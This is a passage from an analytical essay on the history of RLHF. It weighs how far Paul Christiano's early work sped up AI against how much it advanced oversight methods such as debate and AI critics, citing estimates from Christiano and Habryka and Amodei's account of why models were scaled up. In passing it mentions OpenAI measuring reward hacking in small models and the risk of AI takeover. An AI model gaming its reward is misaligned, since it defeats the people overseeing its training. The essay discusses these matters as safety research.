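Labs have come closest to meeting the last condition. When OpenAI presented CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was starting to integrate similar critics into its RLHF labeling. That would be the first step of recursive reward modeling in a commercial product, but the announcement did not name any model trained on the assisted judgments. The public Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models learned from people who could consult language models, but they are tools for training other systems.

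DeepSeekMath-V2 has come closest of any released model to learning from a judge that improves alongside it. DeepSeek achieved this by automating most of the judging in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not.

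## How much earlier RLHF came, and what the lead was worth

A reader of Christiano's 2023 defense argued that his work on RLHF did no good. Either other people would have built RLHF anyway, in which case his work achieved nothing, or they wouldn't have, in which case he is partly to blame for the AI progress that RLHF sped up.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." By the reader's reasoning, scaling up language models wouldn't bring powerful AI any closer either, because somebody else would have done it eventually. He thinks that in most of science and engineering, making things happen sooner is the main effect anyone has. He also argued that even if RLHF did speed up AI, we would have to weigh that downside against the benefits before calling the work harmful.

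He is right that the dilemma fails. A vaccine that arrives two years early saves lives during those two years, even if a rival was certain to develop one later. But his case now depends on how much sooner RLHF came and what people did with the extra time. If it came three years early, oversight research and the products could both start up to three years early. Arguing that the lead was shorter therefore reduces the credit for the research as well as the blame for the products.

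Christiano's phrase "a different way" seems to refer to the design. He wanted to push companies toward a clean, flexible design with a reward they could change, because he thought the alternative was a set of hacks. An adjustable reward is useful for oversight because a team can switch to AI-assisted judgments without changing the rest of the training, but the team can just as easily switch to a measure of how long users keep chatting.

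The lead time is hard to estimate. The parallel inventions suggest it was close to zero for small summarizers and perhaps two years or more for a large general assistant. Christiano has never given a figure. In *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration" and contrasted it with his theoretical research at the time, which he considered strange and difficult enough that nobody else might ever do it.

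### When an early start helps

Here is a simple example with made-up dates. Suppose RLHF for language models arrives in 2019 because of the safety researchers, and would otherwise have arrived in 2022. Debate and similar methods need RLHF, but they also need models that are capable enough to argue or to split up a question. Research on them can get going only when both are available, so:

years gained = max(R′, M) − max(R, M)

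R is the year RLHF arrives, R′ is the year it would have arrived without the safety researchers, and M is the year models become good enough for the next methods.

| Models good enough from | Research starts if RLHF comes in 2019 | Research starts if RLHF comes in 2022 | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | 2022 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |

In the last row, RLHF arrives three years early and the next methods gain nothing, because everyone has to wait for better models anyway.

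Real models don't become good enough on a single date, but some abilities appear quite suddenly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei gave the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 5 billion parameters always got the sum wrong, while one with 100 billion got it right 70% or 80% of the time, even though the models' general ability to predict text improved smoothly with size. If the ability to argue well in a debate also appears suddenly, years of experiments on smaller models could produce very little.

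Some benefits of an early start don't depend on M. In all three rows, the team gets three extra years of practice with labelers and reward models. It can also measure reward hacking on small models, as OpenAI did in 2020. A working system can also convince other researchers in 2019 that learning from human judgments is practical, even if debate has to wait until 2023. But these benefits still depend on R′, and they fade, because the early team's experience is no longer rare once product teams at several companies have trained models with RLHF.

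The same calculation applies to products, with M replaced by the year models become good enough to sell as assistants. If that year is 2021, RLHF's early arrival also brings the products forward by a year. Christiano responds that R′ isn't a fixed date, because he expected others to build RLHF once it mattered commercially. In that case, RLHF's early arrival brings the products forward only by the time a motivated company would have needed to catch up.

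That is a reasonable point, but it limits the benefits too. If companies would have built RLHF soon after it became profitable, the lead helps oversight research only if models are good enough for that research before they are good enough to sell. Models were good enough for research on summarizing books in pieces before they were good enough to sell, but ChatGPT was a commercial success well before anyone had used debate to train a model to give better answers.

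### Off by two orders of magnitude

Christiano has said roughly where he expected M to be, though as a model size rather than a date. He thought debate and decomposition (splitting up tasks, as in amplification) would start to work in interesting ways with models the size of "curie", but later wrote that he was off by a factor of about 100.

OpenAI did not disclose the size of curie, one of four versions of GPT-3 that it offered to developers. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, estimated that curie had about 6.7 billion parameters by running the four versions on tests that OpenAI had used in the GPT-3 paper. On one test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, curie scored 68.5%. OpenAI had reported 67.4% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, 62.8% for the next size down and 70.9% for the next size up. Results on the other tests also supported the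 estimate. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive but not ironclad, since OpenAI might have changed its models after the paper.

Christiano didn't specify whether he meant 100 times curie's parameters or 100 times its training compute. The first would be about 670 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of GPT-3. The second would mean a model of about 67 billion parameters, because training a model ten times bigger on ten times as much text takes about 100 times the compute. He did say that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working later.

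Model size is a poor guide to capability when comparing models built several years apart. The model that Wells and colleagues trained with debate in 2026 had 30 billion parameters, less than five times the estimate for curie, but it also benefited from years of improvements in training methods. The argument depends on when models became capable enough, which was later than Christiano had planned for.

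He concluded that if the follow-up methods had to wait for better models, safety researchers could have let other people build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

How much damage it does depends on the method:

- The book-summary project used GPT-3 and RLHF in 2021. It gained from the lead if nobody else would have had RLHF ready by then, which seems likely.
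- OpenAI's first critique models, in 2022, used supervised fine-tuning. They gained practice and trained staff from the earlier work, but they didn't have to wait for RLHF.
- CriticGPT used the full RLHF procedure in 2024. For the lead to have brought it forward, RLHF would have had to arrive in 2024 or later without the safety researchers.
- Training with debate took at least as long to show results, so the same condition applies.

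The condition in the last two cases is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that companies would have developed RLHF once it was worth money to them. The more confident we are that others were about to build RLHF, the less we can credit the early work with helping debate.

This is partly hindsight, because nobody in 2017 knew when language models would be good enough. If a researcher had thought 2021 and 2023 equally likely, with the other dates as in the example, the expected gain would have been half a year of research. That might have justified the project even though the actual gain could be zero. Researchers also found out that they needed something better by trying the next methods on GPT-3 and failing.

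The argument for waiting also assumes that the same people had something better to do. Christiano didn't name the approaches that would have suited smaller models, and it isn't clear that three more years of theory and toy experiments would have been worth more than a working RLHF system. But someone who thinks that work would have been more valuable can accept everything Christiano says about lead time and still conclude that he chose the wrong project.

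### Estimates of the cost

People in this argument usually measure the harm as the amount of time by which the work brought powerful AI closer. There are three main estimates:

| Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano's | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 |
| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano's | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT |
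| 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka's | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition |

Christiano called the first of these a wild guess. He thought he was probably among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% comes to about four days.

In a group of about 300 people, the average member contributes a few tenths of a percent, so the estimate depends on who is counted. Christiano expects safety researchers to cause only a small part of AI progress because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Critics respond that most machine learning researchers weren't trying to build general AI. One participant in a later discussion argued that safety researchers did a small share of all work on AI capabilities but a much larger share of the work done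 by people who took general AI seriously. If that smaller group mattered most to AI progress, the estimate of a few days is too low.

Habryka proposed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that it could easily vary by half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products taking off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of this to reach $10 billion, which he thought was plausible for the biggest AI product in years. When an analyst estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised his own estimate of its impact by half.

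Christiano at first thought this was unreasonable. He said that if you gave that much credit to ChatGPT and did the same for GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else, the total would far exceed the change you were trying to explain. He later noted, in Habryka's favor, that when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

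Christiano was probably willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment. That is 2% to 5% of the total, and he guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. His one-to-four-week range was his overall guess about what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

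Another participant thought Habryka's totals were far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. If ChatGPT's share stays the same, the extra investment falls to between $1 billion and $2.5 billion. That is still 2% to 5% of the total, so the lower figure wouldn't change Christiano's number of weeks, which depends on the percentage.

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought this money would do more damage than most. He expected a good part of it to go directly into building general AI, and guessed that this gave it three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Neither man's estimate is based on much evidence, and both said they were guessing.

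None of these figures is an estimate of the harm done by RLHF's early arrival. The first covers one person's work, including work on language models that had nothing to do with human feedback. The other two cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after Christiano had left. ChatGPT also had a better base model than GPT-3 and a simple chat window, and it was free. To estimate how much the early RLHF work contributed to ChatGPT's effect, we need to know how much of that effect was due to RLHF, and how likely it is that OpenAI would have lacked RLHF in late 2022 without the safety team's projects.

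Habryka thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. If that impact was 12 weeks, the middle of his range, and there was an even chance that OpenAI would otherwise have lacked RLHF, the part due to early RLHF research is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5, or three weeks. Christiano thought that a version trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If ChatGPT's impact was 2.5 weeks, RLHF accounted for 10% of it, and there was a 25% chance of OpenAI lacking RLHF, the part due to early research is about half a day. Apart from Habryka's one half, these fractions are only illustrations, but they show where the two men disagree. Their estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about five, and the combined fractions differ by a factor of ten.

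How much earlier RLHF came is also an incomplete measure of its effect. Habryka's biggest worry about ChatGPT was that it drew Microsoft and Google into a race, which he thought would make them harder to regulate. Another participant replied that big companies often welcome regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford.

### Whether a week now is worth a week later

Christiano also argued in 2023 that if companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt when they caught on. He thought this would have canceled out most of the benefit of going slower.

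By October 2023 he was more willing to call acceleration harmful. He told Patel that slower AI development was quite good on balance, and that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though much less harm than speeding up AI as a whole. ChatGPT had at least made governments start to prepare. If it hadn't attracted so much attention, he said, GPT-4 or its successor probably would have, leaving less time to react.

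He guessed that if AI development slowed down by a year now, researchers would later make up six to eight months of the delay by quickly making the easy advances they had missed. That would leave a real delay of four to six months, which he thought was still worth having because governments and researchers were now using the time. He continued to think that alignment research does much more to reduce the risk of an AI takeover than to speed up AI, but he accepted that people who worry mainly about other dangers, such as authoritarian governments using obedient AI, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

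Christiano's reasons for discounting the harm also apply to the benefit. He expects the great majority of useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. If so, an extra year of debate research, like a year's delay, is worth much less in 2021 than it would be once researchers have such systems. The case for the early work then depends on whether it improves the later work, for instance by leaving behind methods and experienced people.

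### Scaling models for the sake of RLHF

The estimates for ChatGPT take OpenAI's language models as given, which is harder to justify if the models were scaled up for RLHF. Dario Amodei, who helped build them, called RLHF on top of language models "the whole reason" for scaling the models up. The existing ones "weren't smart enough" for it, he said in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among its founders that Anthropic recorded.

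Amodei had already given Karen Hao this motive in 2019, before ChatGPT. But "the whole reason" is too strong, because his cofounder Chris Olah added a second motive in the same Anthropic recording. Olah said the scaling work took place within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take AI and safety seriously.

RLHF research is a better reason for building GPT-2 than for building GPT-3. OpenAI's first RLHF system for language ran on a version of GPT-2, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2. Getting RLHF to work therefore did not require GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, which was about 100 times the scale of GPT-2. Hao reports that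 Amodei had a different argument for that step. He wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible and then hold the model back, so that the company would be ahead of less careful competitors and have time to make the model safe.

Other people at OpenAI had their own reasons to build bigger language models. Hao writes that Greg Brockman, one of the founders, wanted to raise the company's profile, and that Sam Altman wanted to attempt something as ambitious as possible. OpenAI would probably have built them without any interest in RLHF, but perhaps not as soon.

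Even a small delay to GPT-2 could have had larger effects. Microsoft was considering investing in OpenAI in early 2019, and Bill Gates was the main skeptic. Hao reports that researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that April, and that it persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft then supplied the supercomputer for GPT-3. If the safety team's wish for a model it could talk to helped OpenAI produce GPT-2 on time, it may also have helped OpenAI get the funding for GPT-3.

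The earlier example removed only OpenAI's RLHF projects from history, so M stayed fixed. Without the safety researchers, the models would have come later too. Suppose RLHF arrives in 2022, as in that example, but models good enough for the next methods arrive in 2023 instead of 2021. Oversight research then also starts in 2023 instead of 2021, so the safety researchers seem to have gained two years of it.

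But those years may not add any time for research before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2035 in the real history and in 2037 in the other, where everything happens two years later. Researchers then have 14 years to work on oversight in both. An early RLHF system adds research time only to the extent that it doesn't also bring the danger forward, and scaling up the models almost certainly does. If half of the two-year delay would have disappeared through the catching up Christiano describes, dangerous AI arrives in 2036 in the other history. That leaves 13 years there, so the early start adds one year of research time.

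Christiano thinks the big argument that people like him did harm comes from their part in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff." A critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The critic acknowledges that the piece isn't balanced, and the guess has no calculation behind it. It is much larger than the other guesses, which are in days and weeks, largely because it includes the scaling.

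We can't fully adopt Christiano's separation if Amodei is right about his own motives. A safety team that wanted RLHF for language models also wanted better language models, and it was in a position to build them. Amodei kept this position after he left OpenAI, telling the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that Anthropic saw large models as a kind of infrastructure and a "prerequisite" for the safety research it cared about. He also said that models with some of the properties that worried him about future systems had existed for only a couple of years. If that is true, much of the useful research could not have started before GPT-3, however early RLHF came, and the people who wanted to do that research had a reason to create GPT-3.
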